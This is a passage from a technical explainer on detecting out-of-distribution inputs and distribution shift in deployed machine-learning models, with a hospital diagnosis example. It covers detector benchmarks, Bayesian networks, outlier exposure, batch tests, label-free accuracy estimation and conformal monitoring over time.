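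Reconstruction error measures how much of a representation is lost when it is compressed to the main directions of variation in the training data and then rebuilt. Which scores worked best also depended on the training method. When VGG-13 was trained with a loss that let it decline to answer for a penalty, Mahalanobis distance was also among the best scores on images far from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe an earlier comparison of 21 scores on 56 ImageNet networks that shared one design but had different training recipes. No score was best for every recipe.

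They relate the winners to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images of a class nearly the same representation, aligned with the weights for that class. VGG-13 showed strong collapse, while the transformers showed little. Comparing an image with a class average makes more sense when the whole class lies close to that average. They used measurements of collapse alone to predict a shortlist of good scores for networks of another convolutional design. The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best fixed score. But a random shortlist of the same size worked about as well among 47 ImageNet networks, so the method does not yet help with larger models.

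### Harder tests and faulty ones

CLIP-like models can compare an image with any words, which allows another kind of score. A detector adds up the image's similarities to the names of the familiar classes, then divides that sum by the image's total similarity to those names and a list of other words. If the familiar names contribute 2 and the other words 6, the score is 0.25, and the detector flags the image as probably outside the familiar classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 18% for a detector of this kind on photographs of textures, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs that researchers checked by hand, the FPR95 was 61%.

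Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation images that a recent relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 for which they could agree on a class outside ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled as an electric ray. Most test images of unfamiliar classes come from other collections, so a detector can score well by recognizing a different style of photograph. These 655 images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, which removes that clue.

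Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on eight classifiers. The best combination, DINOv3-7B with a version of relative Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR95 of 64%. DINOv3-7B is a very large network pretrained on 1.7 billion images. For a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the best score had an FPR95 of 80%. CLIP-like models did worse with ordinary confidence scores (87% at best), and no combination of any kind got below 51%. These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average, because the test used unusually difficult images that people had already mistaken for familiar classes. However, hospitals most need warnings about cases that people also mistake for something familiar.

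A detector can also score badly because the test is faulty. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The test counted memos as foreign, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's sample of ordinary documents included them, so the detector correctly accepted them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets for the same fault and found no sign that it is common.

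### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that scores from an ordinary classifier will always fail on some foreign inputs, because training does not require the network to represent what makes those inputs different. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the representations of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, because fur and a face are enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The patient with a blood clot poses the same problem if the features that separate pneumonia from heart failure are ordinary in her case.

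Li and colleagues measured how much information is missing in larger networks by training a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and foreign images, using labels that a real detector would not have. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of near-OOD photographs, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even for DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses the representations is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

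A detector may fail to use the necessary information even when the representation contains it. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions of the representation raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but finding those directions required foreign examples. The best directions for one foreign dataset also made detection worse on others. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings with documents, text and images. A classifier trained with labels detected the difference with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector that learned from ordinary data alone matched its performance, although some came fairly close. On the memos, for example, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985.

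Scores based on confidence have a further weakness, because confidence can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the label is ambiguous and a network's confidence should be low. Li and colleagues found that the scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Photographs of striped textures caused the opposite problem. They were unlike the training data, but networks classified them as confidently as ordinary images.

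Across 14 ImageNet networks and three foreign datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for three other scores based on logits. The scores did worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs from image captions, which the model's training data did not include, FPR95 was at least 95% for all four scores.

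With an FPR95 of 60%, a system can catch 40% of foreign inputs while rejecting 5% of ordinary ones, so detection may still be worthwhile. But the experiments of Li and colleagues show that its success depends on whether a foreign input happens to differ in a way the network has learned to represent, and a designer who has only ordinary data cannot check that.

### Does uncertainty about the model help?

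A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, so it can separate uncertainty about the model from the ambiguity of the input. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the model is an unreliable warning sign for unfamiliar inputs because it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even if none of the new data resemble the unfamiliar input.

Suppose a model predicts the diagnosis from a straight-line relation with age. With a hundred times as many adult records, the uncertainty about the slope and the uncertainty about the prediction for a six-year-old both fall to a tenth, even though the hospital still has no records of children. In an experiment with three classes of images, Li and colleagues found that detection of inputs outside the training data got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a network with a single set of weights.

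The objection is weaker for flexible models. If a blood clot test was negative for every training patient, more such records don't narrow the plausible range for the test's weight, so a Bayesian network's prediction for a patient with a positive result can stay uncertain. How much uncertainty remains therefore depends on which alternatives the model allows.

Accounting for uncertainty about the model can also help detect unfamiliar inputs when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) describes ordinary and Bayesian networks trained on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits. The networks were tested on pictures of clothing and other images unlike the training data, with the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the detection score.

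| Training digits | AUROC on clothing, ordinary network | AUROC on clothing, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

When trained on 500 digits, the Bayesian network was also more accurate at reading digits (93% against 84%), which may explain part of its advantage in detection. With 5,000 digits, the two networks' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, but the gap in detection remained. Both networks got better at detection with more data, so the decline that Li and colleagues describe had not begun at 5,000 digits.

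In a second experiment, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The Bayesian version improved the entropy score's AUROC by only about one point. A score that measured only uncertainty about the model did much worse than ordinary entropy, with an AUROC of 0.56 on textures compared with 0.96 for entropy. An ensemble's disagreement is a similar measure, and in Xia and Bouganis's tests it was also a worse signal than a single network's entropy.

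### Training on known exceptions

If ordinary data cannot reveal what makes foreign inputs different, designers can add foreign examples to the training. *Outlier exposure* trains a network to be unsure about a set of sample outliers:

$$L=\underset{\text{ordinary}}{\text{average}}\;\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\;\underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{average}}\;\ell\bigl(f(x'),u\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and *u* gives every class the same probability. With the hospital's two diagnoses, the second term is lowest when the network assigns each diagnosis a 50% probability for every outlier. The constant α sets how much that term matters compared with accuracy on ordinary patients.

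Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in this way, using photographs of other objects as the outliers. It detected most kinds of new image better than an ordinary network did, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. Its accuracy on familiar classes also fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, which included blurred or noisy photographs and pictures from other collections. A network that has learned to be unsure about unusual images will also be unsure about unusual images of familiar classes. At the second hospital, such training might improve the detection of blood clots but make the diagnosis of older patients worse. The experiment used one network design and one set of outliers, so the loss of accuracy may differ with others.

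A designer can instead add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, had warned that no finite sample can represent everything outside the familiar classes. They proposed a fairer test, in which a designer tunes a detector on one set of outliers and measures its performance on others. On large, realistic images, the methods of that time did little better than chance in this test.

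These results support training on exceptions that a designer can name in advance. A hospital that knows its patients may have blood clots can collect records of patients who do and add clots as a third diagnosis. The model's task is then to recognize a known illness, so the usual guarantees hold, but this does not help with illnesses that nobody thought to include.

Pretraining on a wide range of images extends the same idea to exceptions that nobody has listed. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of object represents many differences that are unnecessary for classifying pneumonia and heart failure. Li and colleagues accept that such pretraining generally improves detection. Using the maximum softmax probability, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 77% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 56% for the very large DINOv2 network.

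Part of the gain can come from pretraining on the classes that are supposed to be new. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on that collection were much better at detecting these images, although their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. CLIP's success with drawings is ambiguous for the same reason. This may not matter to a hospital, because a detector that recognizes blood clots from its pretraining is still useful, but it makes it harder to predict how the detector will handle a disease that nobody has seen before.

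### Foreign origin or likely error?

A hospital may not need to know where a patient comes from if it can tell when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

| Patients | Number | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 45 |
| Older patients from the second hospital | 90 | 9 |
| Patients with a blood clot | 10 | 10 |

A perfect detector of patients outside the training data would refer everyone in the last two groups to a doctor. Those 100 referrals would catch 19 of the model's 64 errors, and the other 81 referrals would be older patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. A score that predicts errors only moderately well might catch 32 errors with the same number of referrals.

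Researchers who take this view count how many wrong predictions a system accepts, averaged over all thresholds, and treat errors on familiar and foreign inputs alike. Simple scores look better by this standard. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images for both convolutional networks and transformers. The two researchers also cite a study of medical images in which no score did better than the maximum softmax probability across every source of failure.

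But a count of errors gives them all equal weight. If the 32 errors were all among ordinary patients, the hospital would miss every blood clot, and a missed clot can kill. Scores based on confidence are likely to miss such cases, because the softmax probability reliably indicates error only on data like the training data. If the measurements of a patient with a clot look like a clear case of pneumonia, the network will assign a high probability to the wrong diagnosis.

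Adding a second kind of score does not reliably solve this. Li and colleagues put the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and summed them. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on other foreign images. When both the output and the representation are ordinary, neither score reveals the clot. The hospital would need information that the network doesn't use, such as a blood test for clots or a doctor's examination.

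## How can designers tell that a deployed model has left the conditions it was trained for?

Designers of a deployed model can use more evidence than a single input. They can specify in advance the conditions under which the model may operate, compare batches of new inputs with the training data, and track the model's scores over time.

### Declaring an operating range

Chemists use models to predict whether a substance is toxic from features of its molecules. For regulatory use, guidance from the OECD, an international economic organization, requires a defined *applicability domain*, the set of substances for which a model's predictions count as reliable. No single way of defining it has become standard. The simplest check accepts a substance if every feature lies within the range found in the training data. Another accepts it if it is close enough to the training substances. A third uses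 *leverage*:

$$h(x)=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

Here *x* lists the new substance's features, preceded by a 1 for the model's constant, and each row of *X* does the same for one training substance. In least-squares regression, errors in the fitted weights increase the expected squared error of a prediction by *h* times the noise variance. A common rule is to reject substances whose leverage is more than three times the training average, which is the number of weights divided by the number of training substances.

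Suppose a model has 100 training substances and two features with a correlation of 0.9. Including the constant it has three weights, so the limit is 0.09. A substance that is 2 standard deviations above average on both features has a leverage of 0.05. One that is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second has a leverage of 0.82, although a range check would probably accept it. (Leverage is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training input, on a different scale.)

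For driverless vehicles, the corresponding idea is the *operational design domain*, which means the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that makers designed the vehicle to drive in. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a "Level 4" vehicle as one that drives without human intervention, but only within specific, restricted areas.

An approved range can still include conditions that the vehicle handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might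 flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The filing gives no cause, so floods may or may not have been rare in the training data, but the car failed to respond safely to water it had detected.

In other cases, recognition itself may have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven Waymo cars that drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

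The hospital could declare that its model is for adults only. An age check would then reject the six-year-old without any OOD score. But a declared range covers only differences that somebody anticipated and that the record shows, so it would not exclude the patient with a blood clot, whose measurements look ordinary.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 is exceptional, and a detector catches 80% of exceptional patients and raises false alarms for 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 patients, it catches 80 of the 100 exceptional ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms are correct. An alarm still raises the probability that a patient is exceptional from 0.1% to 1.6%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.02%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 0.08% of ordinary patients and still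 catch 80% of the exceptional ones.

Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed exceptions. The table compares three possible thresholds for one detector on the same 100,000 patients.

| Threshold | Exceptions caught | Exceptions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 999 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 4,995 |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 24,975 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one catches 30 more exceptions and adds 3,996 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed exception does more than 133 times as much harm as a false alarm. Moving from the medium threshold to the loose one catches only 15 more and adds 19,980 false alarms, so the ratio has to exceed 1,332. A missed blood clot might be that harmful, but a slightly wrong estimate of the length of a hospital stay would not be.

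More generally, the system should flag a score *s* if

$$\frac{p(s\mid\text{exceptional})}{p(s\mid\text{ordinary})}>\frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where *C_F* is the cost of a false alarm, *C_M* the cost of a miss, and π the share of exceptional inputs. If π is 0.001 and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 2. The system should then flag scores that are at least twice as common among exceptional patients as among ordinary ones. If the two costs were equal, a score would have to be 999 times as common.

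Designers can measure how ordinary patients score, but they have to guess both π and the scores for exceptions that nobody has seen. They can instead set the threshold by how many cases people have time to review. If doctors can check 50 of every 1,000 patients, the hospital can flag the 5% of ordinary patients with the highest scores. This controls the workload but doesn't guarantee how many exceptions the doctors will see.

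### Testing a batch of inputs

Comparing many patients' records can reveal a change that no single record would show. A *two-sample test* estimates how often two sets of data from the same distribution would differ as much as the old and new records do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old patients and 18% of the new ones are under 50, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points.

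The number of patients a test needs depends on the size of the change. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations in a feature's average, a batch needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{level}}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 780 patients. (This treats the old average as known exactly. Comparing with 10,000 old records raises the number to about 850.)

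If the hospital tests 100 features, it also has to keep false alarms from accumulating. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the tests, which leaves 0.05% for each. This raises the first *z* value to 3.48 and the batch to about 1,870 patients, only 2.4 times as many as a single feature requires.

These tests cannot find a single exceptional case. One patient who is 3 standard deviations above average raises the average of 780 patients by 0.004 standard deviations, about a tenth of its ordinary chance variation. If 1 in 1,000 new patients is like this, the average shifts by 0.003 standard deviations, and the hospital would have to treat about 870,000 patients, including about 870 of the exceptional ones, to detect the shift.

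Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. The hospital trains it on half of each set and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed and the sets are equally large, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 55% or more on 1,000 test records would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts. Unlike tests of single features, the classifier can detect a changed combination of features, such as young patients with high levels of the heart marker.

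In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated shifts such as noise, rotated images and missing examples of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each pixel value separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
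| Test the network's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the probabilities that a trained network gives to each class worked best overall, and a designer who already has the network can do this with little extra work. The classifier did badly with small batches because it had to learn the difference from very few examples. The averages depend on which shifts were tested, and these included faint noise that was hard to detect no matter how many images were used.

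Detection also depended on the share of images that had changed. With 100 new images, the test on class probabilities detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detecting single outliers may work better when so few inputs have changed. They also acknowledge that inputs can shift without changing a network's output. If patients with blood clots get the same probabilities as patients with pneumonia, a test on those probabilities cannot detect them, however large the batch.

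A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's official training and test sets differ significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this hardly affects accuracy. Tests on large batches are more likely to detect such harmless shifts. With 100,000 patients, the hospital would usually detect a shift of 0.009 standard deviations in one feature, which is far too small to matter for most diagnoses.

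### Estimating accuracy without labels

To judge whether a shift is harmful, the hospital needs the model's accuracy on the new patients, but their confirmed diagnoses may take weeks to arrive. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which tends to be too high after a shift because a network can remain confident when it is wrong.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction called *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose the model diagnoses 90% of a labelled set of ordinary patients correctly. The hospital finds the confidence level that 90% of these patients exceed, say 0.70. If only 78% of the new patients exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method assumes only that the share of patients above the cutoff still roughly matches the share diagnosed correctly,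 so a confidence of 0.70 need not mean a 70% chance of being right.

The hospital can also estimate the error rate by training two networks from different random starting weights and measuring the share of new patients on whom they disagree. The next table gives the average difference between true and estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence on ordinary data. Their version of the threshold method measured confidence by entropy.

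| Type of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The thresholded estimates were often close enough to be useful, but all three methods did much worse on subtypes absent from training, which is where designers most need a warning. The two networks can also make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the estimated accuracy too high.

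*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares many networks and finds that when their accuracy on shifted data follows a straight line against their accuracy on ordinary data, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow nearly the same line. Designers can find the agreement line without new labels. If agreement falls by 0.6 on the probit scale between the two hospitals, they would expect accuracy to fall by 0.6 as well, for example from 90% to 75%. If the agreement points do not form a line, designers know not to trust the estimate. The paper explicitly does not claim the pattern is universal.

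No method can work for every kind of shift, because a model's accuracy can differ even when the new inputs are the same. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure whenever a blood marker is positive, and pneumonia otherwise. At the first hospital, half the patients have each illness, and the marker is positive in 90% of heart-failure patients and 30% of pneumonia patients. The model is right 80% of the time, and 60% of all patients have a positive marker. At a second hospital, 84% of patients have a positive marker.

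If a positive or negative marker means what it did before, 75% of the positive patients still have heart failure and 87.5% of the negative ones still have pneumonia, so accuracy is 77%. If instead heart failure has become more common and the illnesses affect the marker as before, a positive share of 84% means that 90% of the patients have heart failure, and accuracy is 88%. If the laboratory has changed its test, accuracy could be almost anything.

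Garg and colleagues prove the general result that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, designers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions leave a single possible rule linking the new inputs to the answers. Data from more new patients would only make the 84% figure more precise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for methods that output a set of possible diagnoses. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance assume that the rule has not changed.

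A network trained on few examples of a class also often mistakes that class for a common one with high confidence. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust confidence separately for each predicted class. Over three image tasks, including diagnosing skin lesions, this reduced the average error of several methods for estimating accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points. The error of the best method fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points. The researchers then tested a network only on the two rarest of its ten classes, the rarer of which had a hundredth as many training images as the most common class. The adjustment reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

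### Monitoring over time

If a hospital tests every week, at the 5% level, whether its patient population has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 independent weeks without any real change is 93%. A *conformal test martingale* avoids this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets that something has changed.

For each new patient, the monitor computes a score, such as the model's uncertainty, and ranks it against the scores of earlier patients on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which each patient multiplies as follows:

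$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\eta_t\,(p_t-\tfrac12)\bigr)$$

Here *p_t* is the patient's rank and η_t is the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the patient. With a bet of 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The multiplier averages 1 as long as nothing changes, so no betting strategy makes money on average. *Ville's inequality* then implies that, if nothing ever changes, a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so, however long it runs. When real changes are rare, though, more than 5% of alarms can be false. If the scores rise and every new patient ranks at 0.7, a gambler who always bets 1 reaches 20 units after 17 patients.

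In this simple version, new patients join the pool that later patients are ranked against, so a changed population eventually looks normal. An improved version ranks every patient against a fixed reference set and charges a small fee on each bet, because the reference set represents the original population imperfectly. But a gambler who bets for a long time before the population changes loses money to the fee and has to win it back after the change.

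Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve the second problem by dividing the initial unit among many gamblers, who each hold their share in cash until a different starting date. The gambler who starts just after a change has lost nothing, but has only a small share. If the change comes after 4,000 patients, that share is about 2.5 millionths of a unit. On its own, it would have to double about 23 times to reach 20 units, while a full unit would have to double about four times. If the change came after 8,000 patients, the share would need only about one more doubling.

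In one simulation, the earlier method's typical delay in detecting a change grew from 24 observations when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The new method's delay grew much more slowly. In a test on photographs, after 8,000 normal images, the new method took 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm and the earlier one took 245. Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth is unavoidable. If a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the change.

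In that experiment, every image after the change was heavily corrupted. Rare exceptions are much harder to detect, because the average rank has to differ from ½ by more than the error the fee allows for. With 1,000 reference patients, the simplest version of the fee allows for an error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence. Even if every exceptional patient scored higher than all ordinary ones, exceptional patients would have to make up about 9% of patients before a steady bet could be expected to make money. With 10,000 reference patients, they would still have to make up about 3%. If an illness affected 1 patient in 1,000, such a monitor would not raise an alarm however long it ran.

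In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones with two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the model's errors, which requires the right answers soon after the predictions. When the input monitor detects a shift, the system reweights the old data to match the new inputs, and the error monitor raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual.

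| Input monitor | Error monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Quiet | A mild change in the inputs, which reweighting can handle |
| Reacts | Alarm | Inputs too far from the training data for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | The rule linking input to answer has changed |

On data from a survey of medical spending, the error monitor detected a changed rule after 116 cases on average. A method with a comparable guarantee, which directly tracks how often the model's predicted ranges miss the true value, took 537 cases. The error monitor was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets. But when the right answers arrive months late, the hospital has only the input monitor, which cannot detect a changed rule.

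The guarantee also requires that, when nothing has changed, the scores behave as if they came in random order. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions whether this holds when the model producing the scores keeps learning from new inputs, since its updates can change the scores even if the patients stay the same.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Abstention and human review help when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A doctor who sees only the patient's record and the model's confident diagnosis of pneumonia may also miss the blood clot, so the hospital should let the reviewer order further tests. The hospital also needs a plan for when no reviewer is free. A driverless car cannot simply hand over the decision while it is moving, so it needs a safe default, such as stopping before the water.

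Another response is to switch to a fallback model. For weather, the physics-based model HRES is a natural choice, since it was more accurate than the AI models both when records occurred and when a model had forecast one. A weather service could run both kinds of model and use HRES whenever either predicts values near the record. The AI forecast alone is not a sufficient trigger, because the networks trained without strong cyclones never predicted an extreme storm.

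A good fallback must use knowledge that still applies in the new conditions, such as the laws of physics or a treatment guideline for children. Simplicity alone does not make a fallback safer. For example, the linear support vector machine was more confident about the six-year-old than about any adult.

When unlabelled data fit more than one explanation, confirmed diagnoses for some of the new patients can show which is right. In the example with the blood marker, the model's accuracy was 77% under one explanation and 88% under the other. Diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen patients would distinguish the two more than nine times in ten. Rabanser and colleagues instead label the inputs that their classifier most confidently identifies as new, and treat low accuracy of the deployed model on these inputs as a sign that the shift is harmful. This method needs fewer labels to find a problem, but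 it doesn't measure average accuracy, because the chosen cases are the most unusual ones. A hospital that can do both should confirm diagnoses for some patients chosen at random and some chosen because they look unusual.

Retraining the whole model on only a few new labels can make it less reliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a flexible classifier can overfit a small set of ambiguous new cases and become overconfident about them. The paper proposes leaving the classifier unchanged and using the labels to train a separate *audit model* that signals where the predictions are uncertain. The hospital could use such a model to decide which patients to refer to a doctor while it collects enough records to retrain.
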